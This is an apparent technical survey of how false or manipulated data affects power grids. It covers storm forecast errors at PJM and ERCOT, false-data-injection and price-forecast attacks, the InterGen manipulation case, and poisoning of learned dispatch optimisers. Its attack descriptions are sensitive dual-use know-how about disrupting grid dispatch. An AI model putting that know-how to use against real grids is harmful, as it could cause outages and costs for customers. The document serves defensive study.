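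The expected record load did not occur. Load during the storm peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January, so the forecast for the 27th was at least 7,300 MW too high. PJM found that the effective temperature, which also accounts for wind, had been 6 °F higher than forecast. Closed schools and offices reduced demand further. PJM has to publish its day-ahead load forecast by 13:00, but schools usually announce closures between 22:00 and 5:00.

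Later forecasts did not remove the error. According to PA Environment Digest (2026), PJM projected on 27 January that demand would peak at 145,300 MW on the 29th and 148,000 MW on the 30th. The first projection was about 5,300 MW too high and the second at least 7,900 MW. PJM says in its own review that the weather forecasts were significantly colder than the actual temperatures all week, even a day ahead. This weakens the argument that repeated forecasts will correct a false one. Repeated forecasts help when they include new information, but not when each update repeats the same mistake.

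A different forecast might have revealed the problem. Enverus, which sells energy forecasts, reported a day-ahead error of 1.83% for its own model from 26 to 30 January, against 3.89% for PJM's. Enverus has a commercial interest in the result and chose which week to publish, but the comparison suggests that checking independent forecasts against each other can help reveal errors during a storm.

The main cost of the cautious schedule was "uplift", the payments PJM makes to plants when the market price doesn't cover the cost of running them as instructed. Romero Luna puts uplift at $805 million for the ten days from 24 January to 2 February, or about $27 for each megawatt-hour of load. The forecast error accounts for only part of this, and Romero Luna does not estimate how much. PJM also scheduled plants early because it worried about fuel and whether they could start in the cold. Gas prices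 were extremely high too. He traces the underlying problem to weak requirements for plants that are paid to be available.

Some of this money bought protection. Fuel-related outages peaked at about 1,600 MW in Fern, compared with 9,500 MW in Elliott, and Romero Luna credits the difference to PJM's more conservative approach. PJM would have spent less if it had known the true load, but it could not have known it on the Friday morning.

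A high forecast can also create some risk of shortage when fuel is limited. To save oil for the expected peaks, PJM asked oil-fired turbines with 32 hours or less of fuel to run only in an emergency from 25 to 27 January. About 5,000 MW of capacity came under this restriction. A false forecast of a Tuesday peak could therefore lead an operator to hold back plants it needs on Sunday, or to burn fuel on Tuesday that it needs on Thursday.

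ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) says that demand in Texas was also lower than originally forecast, partly because of extra cloud cover. Across North America, operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at the highest level, but ordered no disconnections. About a million people did lose power, but this was because ice brought down local lines. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), given to Congress by the head of NERC, calls Fern a near miss and says that milder weather and closures relieved pressure on the system. Fern is weak evidence that grids can withstand bad forecasts in general, because the forecasts in PJM and Texas were too high, which is the safer direction.

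The storms also differ from a deliberate attack in how much the forecast changed per degree and how much warning operators had. PJM attributed about 2,000 MW of its 147,000 MW forecast to temperatures 2 °F colder than on the day of its previous record, or roughly 1,000 MW (0.7% of load) per degree. In the Swiss experiment, planned changes of 1 °F moved some forecasts by more than 5%. Operators knew days in advance that both storms were coming, whereas an attack would probably come without warning.

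### False readings that reach dispatch directly

Operators have time to correct errors in a day-ahead forecast, but false measurements can affect the next five-minute dispatch. In a load redistribution attack, the attacker changes demand readings at many locations while keeping the total the same. This type of false data injection doesn't change a forecast, but it misleads dispatch in the same way as a forecast that puts demand in the wrong place.

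Suppose the western and eastern areas from the earlier example have actual demand of 710 MW and 290 MW, so the 300 MW line can supply the east. If false readings make 100 MW of western demand appear to be in the east, the software calculates that the east needs 390 MW, which is 90 MW more than the line can carry. It then orders an expensive eastern plant to produce 90 MW, or disconnects 90 MW of customers if no plant is available, even though actual demand would not overload the line.

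*Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (Verma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the attacker can also alter readings from solar plants. Earlier studies usually assumed that generator readings were safe, because a control centre can check them directly with a large power station. Many small solar plants have no direct link to the control centre. The study used the 118-bus network with 4,242 MW of demand and modelled 35 of its 54 generators as solar. The false changes to demand had to add up to zero, as did those to solar output.

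| Readings altered | Increase in operating cost per hour | Load disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Solar output only | $3,250 | 34 MW |
| Demand only, at night | $8,700 | 76 MW |
| Both, at peak solar output | $24,100 | 126 MW |

The combined attack raised the cost of running the system by 18%, from about $135,000 an hour, and cut off 3% of demand. The cost increase was about twice the sum of the increases from the other two attacks. The attack worked by making lines appear overloaded. A shortage of generating capacity was not the cause, since the network had more than twice as much as it needed.

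These attacks are large compared with those in the temperature experiments. Verma and colleagues let the attacker change each demand and solar reading by up to half its true value. Reducing the limit on the solar readings to a quarter lowered the extra cost to $15,300 an hour, but still led to 101 MW of disconnections. The attacker also knows the true demand, the line flows and the network layout, and can alter all the demand readings together. The false values satisfy the physical equations that operators use to check measurements. But a town whose demand seemed to jump by 50% within minutes would stand out against its load forecast, and the study doesn't model an operator who might notice this and call the local utility before disconnecting anyone.

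### Restoring power after an outage

Small forecast errors matter most when a system has little spare capacity to absorb them, as when a local utility restarts part of its network after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates such a restart on a 123-bus local network. The utility divides the network into four microgrids, small sections that can run on their own power sources, and reconnects customers in up to four stages. Each stage depends on a forecast of how much power the reconnected customers will use.

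The attacker altered a few weather values in the 72 hours of data used to forecast demand at seven locations. The simulation then tested whether the restoration plan would still work with the true demand.

| Microgrid | Fewest altered values that made the plan fail | Stage that failed | Share of demand not restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not fail | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
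| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The utility reconnected customers in the same order with false forecasts as with genuine ones. The plans failed because they gave most of the power sources fixed outputs and left one source in each microgrid to absorb any difference between forecast and actual demand. That source can change its output a lot in the first stage, but in later stages the plan limits how far it can change at once, to keep the frequency stable. In microgrid 4, the balancing source could absorb a difference of 21 kW in the first stage, but it could not absorb a difference of 22 kW in the second, when demand was 2,844 kW instead of the expected 2,822 kW.

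This is an error of less than 1%, which makes the result alarming but also casts doubt on how much of it is due to the attack. Chao and colleagues assume that forecasts are accurate unless someone tampers with them. Real forecasts for a few streets are often wrong by much more than 1%, especially after a blackout, when heaters and air conditioners all start at once. The study assumes that homes reconnected in the morning initially use 2.33 times their normal power. An area that normally uses 100 kW would draw 233 kW at first and still about 149 kW after 11.5 minutes. An error of a few per cent in that estimate would disrupt the plan for microgrid 4 without any attacker.

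The 81% figure also depends on how the study counts failures. If the plan has no workable solution at one stage, the study counts the customers in that stage and all later ones as unrestored. A crew in the field could reconnect a smaller group first, or wait a few minutes for demand to settle and try again. Some customers would wait longer for power, which can be serious for a hospital or in freezing weather, but a 22 kW error would not normally leave four-fifths of the area without power.

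## What manipulated price forecasts can do

Battery owners, factories and traders act on the prices they expect, so a false price forecast can change demand, whereas a false load forecast only misleads the operator. In the most detailed test so far, factories lost little money to attacks small enough to go unnoticed. The effect on the grid could be larger if many customers followed the same forecast, since their reactions would move the price and set off further reactions.

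### How a false price becomes real demand

Suppose the owner of a 100 MW battery expects cheap power at 13:00 and expensive power at 18:00. The battery will charge at 13:00 and discharge at 18:00. If an attacker swaps the two prices in the owner's forecast, the battery charges at 18:00 instead. At the evening peak, the grid operator loses 100 MW of supply and gains 100 MW of demand, a swing of 200 MW. Ten such batteries using the same forecasting service would cause a swing of 2,000 MW. The grid operator's forecast of net load would be wrong even though nobody had tampered with the operator's data.

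False price forecasts can also affect the day-ahead schedule through traders' virtual bids. If traders wrongly expect real-time prices to be low, they sell more virtual power, which replaces real plants in PJM's 11:00 run. The 14:15 run can add the missing plants.

Customers can limit the damage from a false forecast by bidding with a maximum price. A factory can bid for 10 MW on condition that the price stays under $50. If the actual price is $90, the market rejects the bid, whatever the factory's forecast showed. False forecasts matter more for customers who commit to a fixed quantity in advance, and for those who react to prices without bidding. Operators can have trouble detecting this second group. ERCOT has suggested using machine learning to predict when batteries will charge, and to find small local generators by looking for substations where demand drops as the local price rises.

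### An attack on factory schedules

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer tested how much a false price forecast would cost a factory that shifts its production to cheap hours. Their forecasting model was a convolutional neural network, which here looks for patterns across neighbouring hours. It predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, solar output and wind output. They used German data from 2023 and 2024, and kept November 2024 for testing.

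The simulated attacker knew the model completely and made small changes to its inputs. Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks. The untargeted attack pushed the predicted prices as far as possible from the original forecast. The "mirror" attack tried to make cheap hours look expensive and expensive hours look cheap, by steering each price towards

target = m − 3 · (p − m)

where p is the original forecast for that hour and m is the day's average. If the average is €100, an €80 hour gets a target of €160 and a €120 hour gets a target of €40.

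The factory then used the false prices to plan its day. For a plant that normally draws 1 MW, the scheduling problem was roughly:

minimise Σ p(t) · x(t)

subject to:

- 0.5 ≤ x(t) ≤ 1 + a, in every hour t
- Σ x(t) = 24
- the product in storage never exceeds three hours' normal output, and storage is half full at the start and end of the day.

Here x(t) is the plant's power use in megawatts and a is its extra capacity. The second line requires the plant to complete a normal day's production. Kortmann and Cramer varied a from 5% to 50% and calculated what each schedule would have cost at the actual prices. Without an attack, shifting production cut the electricity bill by 3.2% for the least flexible plant and 8.3% for the most flexible, compared with running steadily all day.

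The researchers measured the perturbation budget ε on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation of the input data. After looking at the altered inputs, they judged that a person would probably notice changes larger than 0.1. At 0.1, the plants kept about 90% of their savings under the mirror attack. At 0.5, the most flexible plants lost all their savings.

The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack's, yet it cost the plants much less. Even at 0.5, they kept more than 70% of their savings. The reason is that this attack often raised or lowered the whole day's prices together. If every forecast price rises by k, the expected cost becomes

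Σ (p(t) + k) · x(t) = Σ p(t) · x(t) + 24k

If a price forecast is €50 too high in every hour, every possible schedule looks more expensive by the same amount, so the cheapest schedule stays the same and the error can be harmless. A forecast with much smaller errors can cost money if it makes the cheaper of two hours look more expensive.

Kortmann and Cramer also modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to split or refine materials. The table gives the results for November 2024 under the mirror attack.

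| Process | Normal power use | Savings without attack | Extra cost at ε = 0.1 | Extra cost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At 0.1, all four kept more than 90% of their savings. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. In tests on each month of 2024, shifting production still saved money in summer under the largest attack, but the savings fell to around zero in winter. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that was hard for the attack to reverse.

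A factory that schedules production around price forecasts is exposed to false ones, a risk it would avoid by running steadily. But if an attack is small enough to go undetected, the factory still pays less for electricity than it would by running steadily. More flexible plants lose more money to an attack, but they lose roughly the same share of what they save by shifting production.

A real attacker would rarely know the forecasting model so well, so these losses look too high. But the mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around the factory's scheduling problem could do more damage.

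The factory's loss is also a poor measure of the effect on the grid. A factory that moves 50 MWh from a €100 hour to a €101 hour pays only €50 more, but it adds 50 MW to demand in the second hour. One factory's move is usually harmless to the grid, because hours with similar prices tend to have similar amounts of spare capacity, but it may be harmful if many factories move to the same hour. The experiment can't show this because it keeps prices fixed however much power the factories use.

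### When the response feeds on itself

A simple model shows what happens when customers' reactions do change the price. Suppose demand falls by b megawatts for each extra dollar customers expect to pay per megawatt-hour, and the actual price rises by c dollars for each extra megawatt of demand. Customers expect the next price to equal the last one. If x is the gap between the expected price and the price that would balance supply and demand, then

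next x = −b · c · x

Suppose c is $0.015 per MW and b is 50 MW per dollar, so that bc is 0.75. A false forecast that is $20 too high cuts demand by 1,000 MW, which lowers the price by $15. Customers then expect a price that is $15 too low and use 750 MW more than they should, which raises the price by $11.25. Each swing is 0.75 times the size of the one before, so the swings shrink. If b is 80 instead, bc is 1.2 and the swings grow.

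| Round | Price gap, b = 50 | Change in demand | Price gap, b = 80 | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$20.00 | −1,000 MW | +$20.00 | −1,600 MW |
| 2 | −$15.00 | +750 MW | −$24.00 | +1,920 MW |
| 3 | +$11.25 | −563 MW | +$28.80 | −2,304 MW |
| 4 | −$8.44 | +422 MW | −$34.56 | +2,765 MW |

If b is above 1/c, or about 67 MW per dollar, a small ordinary forecasting error would start the same swings even without an attacker. Below that threshold, one false forecast does only temporary damage, but an attacker can repeat the manipulation. With b at 50, an attacker who adds $20 every round, always in the direction of the current swing, can build the gap up to $20 / (1 − 0.75) = $80. With b at 20, the same attack produces a gap of only about $29.

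Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, found the same dividing line in a more general model. They compared the percentage changes in demand and supply that follow a 1% change in price. The market is stable if demand always changes by a smaller percentage than supply. Near the balancing price, the ratio of the demand change to the supply change equals bc. They warned that batteries and automated demand response would raise this ratio.

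*Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of an unstable market. Its supply curve comes from data for New South Wales in Australia, where supply rose by 152 MW per dollar, which makes c about 0.0066. The paper's assumptions about demand imply that b is about 166 near the balancing price of $20, so bc is about 1.09. Starting only $1 away from that price caused lasting swings. But the example implies that nearly three-quarters of demand responds to every price change, which is far from how most customers behave.

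A more cautious response to new prices can prevent the swings. If customers move their expectation only halfway towards the latest price, each round multiplies the gap by 0.5 − 0.5bc. With b at 80, this multiplier is −0.1, so a $20 gap shrinks to $2 in one round. Tan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the operator, which sets each period's price and corrects it in proportion to the last mismatch between supply and demand. Smaller corrections make the market slower to adapt but harder to destabilise.

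Tan and colleagues then simulated an attacker who changes the prices that customers' smart meters receive. In a scaling attack, the attacker multiplies the prices by a constant. In a delay attack, the attacker makes the meters use old prices, perhaps by interfering with the servers that set their clocks. They found that these attacks could destabilise the market only if the attacker lowered the prices or delayed them for more than half of customers. In a simulated local network of 1,405 customers, the attacks could overload lines and transformers.

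The finding about lowered prices depends on how customers respond. Tan and colleagues used a demand curve on which a one-dollar change in price affects demand more when prices are low. On a straight-line curve like the one in the table, lowering prices would make the market more stable, and doubling prices would double b. *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (2014) also objects that a real attacker would not be limited to scaling and delaying prices, and models an attacker who can send customers any price.

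### Why real markets are steadier

In today's markets, b is usually small. Many households pay a fixed rate, or one that changes only by time of day, so they have little reason to react when the wholesale price moves. Large buyers can tell the operator in advance how they will respond to prices by submitting bids. Roozbehani and colleagues assumed that customers did not bid, so their operator had to predict demand from past use. Day-ahead markets also publish prices before the day begins, so customers have less to guess.

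Forecasters also use more than the last price, which helps dampen price swings. In Kortmann and Cramer's model, the previous day's prices are one of five inputs. Physical limits help too, since a battery that has charged through one swing has no room to charge through the next. Price caps stop a swing from growing forever, but the price can still move back and forth between the cap and the floor.

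The margin may shrink as Texas and other regions add batteries and flexible loads. How much it shrinks depends on how many of them react without bidding and how many rely on the same forecast. If 40 companies that each control 2 MW of response per dollar all buy the same forecast, b is 80 MW per dollar for anyone who can falsify it. If they use 40 unrelated forecasts, misleading one company affects only 2 MW per dollar.

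### False quantities in a local market

An attacker can also move a price by falsifying the quantities that set it. Sarrieddine and Tajeddine (2026), in *Quantity-Level FDIA in SDR-Based P2P Energy Trading*, tested this in a simulated peer-to-peer market, in which four small local grids trade surplus solar power with one another before turning to the utility. The utility sells power at $120 per megawatt-hour and buys it at $40. Every 15 minutes, the market sets a price between the two. With the study's main settings, the formula simplifies to

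price = 80 + 40 · (1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

where r is reported supply divided by reported demand. When the two are equal, the price is $80.

The attacker intercepted one local grid's reports and changed the quantities in them by 5%, 10% or 20%. In one case, cutting a seller's report from 56.5 to 45.2 kWh lowered r from 0.42 to 0.34 and raised the price from $108.03 to $111.90. Such a change benefits other sellers and makes buyers pay more.

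The largest price change across 54 hours of attacks was $6.55. The most costly attack falsified a total of 3.87 MWh and changed the participants' bills by a combined $265. These sums are small, but the market is also small, with a peak demand of about 3.5 MW.

The three detectors tested caught only 8% to 12% of the false reports and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the genuine ones. They had to decide before the market set the price, using only the local grid's current and past reports. A real market would also have meter readings afterwards. In the example, the seller delivers 11.3 kWh more than it reported, and that difference should show up when the market settles its accounts. Sarrieddine and Tajeddine left out charges for such differences and assumed that the false reports did not affect the actual flow of power.

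### Price errors in Texas

ERCOT's experience shows that false inputs can distort prices in a large market without any attack. Its market validation team checks real-time prices for anomalies, and ERCOT traced most of these to erroneous data from various sources fed into the economic dispatch software. ERCOT did not suggest that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.

The team currently looks for anomalies with fixed rules, a method ERCOT calls time-consuming and prone to errors. Some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that uses statistical tests and several kinds of machine learning to examine prices and dispatch inputs, and early results suggest it finds the causes of anomalies faster.

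ERCOT doesn't say how many anomalies there were or how much money they affected, and an error may stay hidden for months because it is small. But the delay in finding errors matters for forecasting, because a model trained on recent prices will also learn from any that are still uncorrected.

### Who gains, and what the law forbids

A false price forecast costs the plant that relies on it money, but the attacker may not collect that money. In Kortmann and Cramer's test, a hydrogen plant paid an extra €40,900 over a month. That money would go to those who sold power in the expensive hours, so an attacker who owned 2% of that supply would receive about €800. Moving the market price is more profitable. A trader who has bought 10,000 MWh in advance gains $50,000 if the price rises by $5 per MWh. A power plant owner may also profit from a false shortage, while a saboteur may want to cause a shortage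 regardless of profit.

The European Union's wholesale energy market rules, REMIT, ban market manipulation. CMS's *REMIT Update* explains how Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, applied two of the law's definitions of manipulation to the power company InterGen. One covers deception that gives false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of energy. The other covers spreading information that a person knew, or ought to have known, was false or misleading. In the United States, FERC's anti-manipulation rule bans fraud and deceit in the wholesale electricity trade it regulates.

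British power stations send the system operator "Physical Notifications", their best estimates of how much they will generate. According to Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020), InterGen sent false or misleading notifications on four days in October and November 2016. According to CMS, InterGen also overstated the lowest output at which its stations could run steadily, so the operator had to buy more power to keep them running until the evening peak.

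Supply was already tight on those days, and the false information made it look tighter. Current News' *Ofgem fines InterGen £37m for market manipulation in strong message* reported that the operator paid high prices for power it did not need, and that InterGen made about £12.8 million. InterGen had to repay that amount and pay a £24.5 million penalty, reduced because it settled, according to a statement by the EU's energy regulators that Mondo Visione republished.

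InterGen was entitled to send the Physical Notification, which is itself a forecast. The case involved no hacking or machine learning. Such an insider has a much easier task than an outsider who must break into a weather feed and predict how a model will react. The operator also has little independent evidence of what a plant's owner intends to do the next day.

Companies can break the same rules by accident. Ofgem said in *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million* that the company had regularly overstated its plants' minimum output between September 2017 and March 2020, but accepted that the breach was inadvertent. As with ERCOT's price errors, false data kept reaching a live market for a long time.

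Anti-manipulation rules work best against companies that trade under their own names. An outsider who falsified weather data to profit from electricity trades would probably break the rules too, and would need a trading position that investigators could trace. A saboteur who only wants to cause a shortage would not need such a position, so investigators would have no trades to trace.

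## What changes when the optimiser is also a learned model

A conventional solver given a false load forecast still returns a schedule that respects the plant and line limits. A learned optimiser only predicts the schedule, so it can break those limits even when the forecast is correct. A separate check against the physics of the network can catch a broken limit but not a false forecast. By late 2026, developers were applying these models mainly to planning studies, and live dispatch was still a research goal.

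### Why operators want faster answers

Operators test whether the grid would survive a long list of possible failures, called contingencies, such as the loss of a line or a plant. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 of them every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*.

The most accurate calculation uses an alternating-current (AC) model, which includes voltages and reactive power, the part of the power flow that helps hold voltages steady. That model is too slow to run for every case, so the industry often uses a simpler direct-current (DC) approximation that leaves both out. According to the trade magazine POWER, Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven, said in July 2026 that operators analyse only a few of what could be billions of plausible scenarios.

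A faster optimiser could also help operators guard against false forecasts. If one optimisation takes 10 seconds, an operator with five minutes can try 30 versions of tomorrow's load. With a model 85 times faster, the best speed-up that Brookhaven Lab reports for optimisation, the operator could try 2,550, including many in which demand is 5% or 10% above the forecast.

### How a model learns to dispatch

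Researchers use a conventional solver to work out many dispatch problems with different demands, then train a model to reproduce the answers. The model takes the demand at each location and outputs the megawatts for each plant. One common approach, which Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, call the penalty method, looks roughly like this:

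minimise over θ: average of [ ‖p̂ − p*‖² + λ · v(p̂) ]

Here p* is the solver's schedule and p̂ is the model's, which depends on its coefficients θ. The term v(p̂) is the total amount by which p̂ breaks the limits, and λ sets how heavily training penalises this. A solver must satisfy every limit, but training only penalises violations, and only on the training examples. A new combination of demands can therefore still lead the model to produce a schedule that no real grid could follow.

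The danger is greatest for the cheapest schedules because they are usually right at a limit, with the cheap plant running until it reaches full output or its line is full. A small error that keeps the schedule below the limit wastes a little money, but an equally small error that pushes it over the limit appears to save money.

### Two plants and one line

Suppose a western plant produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour and an eastern plant at $50. True demand at 18:00 is 200 MW in the west and 400 MW in the east, and the line between them can carry 300 MW. The cheapest schedule fills the line, so the western plant produces 500 MW and the eastern plant 100 MW, at a cost of $15,000 an hour.

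A learned optimiser with a small error might return 520 MW and 80 MW. This meets demand and appears to save $600 an hour, but would send 320 MW along the line. The table compares that error with the effect of an attacker who lowers the eastern forecast by 60 MW.

| Eastern forecast | Optimiser | West output | East output | Line flow | Shortage at true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW (correct) | Conventional | 500 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW | None |
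| 340 MW (false) | Conventional | 500 MW | 40 MW | 300 MW | 60 MW |
| 400 MW (correct) | Learned | 520 MW | 80 MW | 320 MW | None |
| 340 MW (false) | Learned | 520 MW | 20 MW | 320 MW | 60 MW |

In the last row the errors add up. To meet true demand without overloading the line, the eastern plant has to produce 80 MW more than scheduled, compared with 60 MW in the second row. If it can ramp at 5 MW a minute, the increase takes 16 minutes instead of 12.

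A physics check subtracts western demand from western output, gets a line flow of 320 MW and flags the overload. The operator can then correct the last row to 500 MW and 40 MW, the same schedule as in the second row. That schedule is still 60 MW short of actual demand, but the check does not flag this because total output equals forecast demand and the line is within its limit.

The check also depends on the demand figures. If an attacker raised the western forecast to 220 MW, the calculated flow for a western output of 520 MW would be 300 MW, and the overload would not show until someone repeated the check with live measurements.

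### Repairing a schedule or starting from it

An operator can replace a schedule that breaks a limit with the nearest one that doesn't:

minimise ‖p − p̂‖², subject to all the limits of the original problem

In the example, this turns 520 MW and 80 MW into 500 MW and 100 MW. *Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids* (2022) describes this method and a faster one, which solves a power flow problem and took about a tenth of the time. A power flow calculation computes the flows and voltages that result from given plant outputs, without searching for the cheapest schedule. Such repairs work well only if the prediction was almost right. An attacker who makes the prediction very inaccurate could leave the operator with a schedule that is feasible but expensive.

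Repair does not correct a schedule that is feasible but needlessly expensive. If the model outputs 460 MW and 140 MW, the schedule satisfies every limit, so repair leaves it unchanged even though it costs $1,200 an hour more than necessary.

Using the prediction only as a solver's starting point also guards against wasteful solutions, because the solver continues until its answer passes tests for feasibility and cost. For the DC problem, a bad starting point slows the solver but doesn't change the final cost. The AC problem is harder, and a bad starting point can lead the solver to a more expensive answer or to none before the deadline. This is the most cautious way to use a learned optimiser, but it saves the least time.

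Brookhaven Lab recommends a compromise for GENCO, the neural solver described in its release. GENCO evaluates most scenarios, checks of power balance and limits flag the suspicious ones, and a classical solver recalculates those. A classical solver that takes one second per scenario would need 10,000 seconds for 10,000 scenarios. If GENCO is 30 times faster and the checks flag 2% of the scenarios, the combined method takes about 530 seconds. If the checks flag half of them on an unusual day, it takes about 5,300 seconds, and most of the speedup is lost when operators may need it most.

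Some designs build the repair into the model. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023) adds layers that enforce power balance and reserve requirements. If a predicted schedule were 30 MW short and two plants had 50 MW and 100 MW of unused capacity, such a layer could add 10 MW to the first and 20 MW to the second. The model is trained with these layers, so it learns to produce schedules that are still cheap after the repair.

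### Poisoned training data

Agah and colleagues tested how corrupted training data affects three designs. The attacker altered demand records for a 200-bus test network to make the models schedule too much generation. One design uses the penalty method. Another, DC3, predicts part of the schedule, calculates the rest from the power balance equations and then takes a few steps towards meeting the limits. The last, LOOP-LC, maps every prediction onto a schedule that meets the limits.

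| Design | Cost error before attack | Cost error after | Distance from a feasible schedule before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

LOOP-LC never broke a limit, but the attack roughly tripled its cost error, and a feasibility check would not have detected the increase. LOOP-LC also took about 0.07 seconds to compute, compared with 0.0002 seconds for the penalty method, so the guarantee sacrificed some of the speed that makes learned optimisers attractive.

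Agah and colleagues used a crude attack that could change each demand value by up to 75%, so a record of 100 MW could become anything from 25 to 175 MW. A utility that compared the records with its meter data would surely notice, although the researchers considered the changes hard to spot because most values in their data were small. They also used only 200 samples and gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the data. Given these limits, the ranking of the designs is more useful than the size of the errors.

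### When the model doing the check is wrong

A learned model can also replace the power flow calculation, so the check itself may be wrong. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, trained such a model on 48,600 solved cases for the 14-bus test network to predict voltages and reactive power from the plants' settings and the demand.

Parker searched for settings at which the model would predict a voltage at or above the lower limit of 94% of normal while the true voltage was 90% or less. The search started from ten training examples and targeted nine buses in each. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing no more than two inputs. In one case, changing a single voltage setting by 4% of normal was enough. A separate search for the largest possible error found predictions that were wrong by up to 8% of normal voltage.

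These inputs are settings within the network's allowed ranges, not false data, and the model is wrong about their consequences. The same error could therefore occur on an unusual day with no attacker, especially when generators' voltage settings are near their lower limits. Parker suggests adding more training examples near those limits. The search failed to reach an answer in the remaining 26 attempts, so they don't prove that the model is safe in those cases. Parker also kept demand fixed, and expects varying it to expose worse errors. However, this was one model on a very small network, and an attacker would need some way to influence the plants' settings.

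A power balance check would probably have caught most of these errors. It tests whether the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it, given the voltages the model predicts. On Parker's measure, the average imbalance was 0.3 for the misleading inputs, almost 20 times the average of 0.016 for the training data. Parker did not try to find inputs that would both mislead the model and pass this check.

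### Planning studies and live dispatch

Several of the newest systems are grid foundation models, which learn from a wide range of solved grid conditions so that engineers can adapt one model to several tasks. *A Perspective on Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024) argued for this approach because existing computing methods were falling behind the needs of a less predictable grid. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) presented a model that handles power flow, dispatch optimisation and estimation of the grid's present state. *Two collaborative efforts with Microsoft Research* (2026) described another, GridSFM, which approximates solutions to the AC dispatch problem in milliseconds on networks of 500 to 80,000 buses.

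The GENCO paper reports schedules that cost at most 0.3% more than the best available, and tests on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network. GENCO also did better than DC solvers when up to 20 components had failed, with a median power imbalance about a third as large. The median gives little information about the worst case, which an attacker would look for. GENCO also can't yet be relied on for network layouts absent from its training. The paper does not present it as a replacement for the tools used in real-time operation.

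The best-known application is GridSearch, a Brookhaven system for deciding where data centres and other large loads could connect. It screens thousands of possible connection points, R&D World reported in July 2026. According to Hamann, a developer of the system, simulation studies that once took months or years now take minutes, with speed-ups of up to 1,000 times.

Planning is a safer place to start than live dispatch, because engineers have time to run a full AC study of any site they intend to use. That study should reveal any overestimate of what the site can support, but an underestimate may go unnoticed because nobody runs the full study on a site that the screening has rejected. In live dispatch, an operator may have only minutes to find either error.

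US government funding follows the same order. Brookhaven Lab is leading a three-year, $14.2 million project that aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, roughly as many as MISO calculates in a year. The project focuses on expanding the grid, though its partners include New York's system operator. A Siemens Energy project, which is more directly related to control-room work, will recommend which lines to switch to relieve congestion, and operators will review each recommendation before acting. According to POWER, the Siemens project's current phase should produce a prototype, and nearly all the related federal awards are for early work to test whether an approach is worth pursuing.

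ERCOT's *Grid Transformation Update* (2025) includes machine-learning models for optimal power flow (the network version of economic dispatch) on a technology roadmap that runs to 2028, but ERCOT has not announced a deployment.

### Language-model assistants

Language models are also entering control rooms as assistants that summarise information or suggest actions. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present eGridGPT, a control-room assistant from a US national laboratory, in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*. One proposed use is to match incoming alarms with actions an operator could take. They warn that such models can "hallucinate", or produce false statements, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight. EPRI (2025) has also presented work on using language models with alarm data.

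It is hard to tell how many of these assistants are in regular use. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of its own field, mentions three deployments moving from pilot to production. ERCOT lists recommending emergency actions, including disconnecting customers, as a possible use for an assistant.

Physics checks can verify only part of what an assistant does. If it recommends opening a line, an operator can run a power flow calculation to see whether that would overload another line. But the calculation can't reveal that a summary of 500 alarms omits the important one. To find that out, the operator would have to read the original alarms, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

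### RAND's simulation of many AI users

Even if each AI tool works well, the grid may behave differently when many companies use such tools. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper that has not been through formal peer review. Its "operators" are power plants and load aggregators (companies that supply groups of customers), not control-room operators.

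At each step, the simulation picks one company at random, which then chooses how much to generate or consume. The chance that it chooses option a is

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u is the company's payoff, which falls when total supply and demand don't match, and the sum covers all the options open to it. A higher T makes the best option more likely, but bad choices still happen. If there are two options and T · u is 5 points lower for the worse one, the company will choose it about once in 150 turns.

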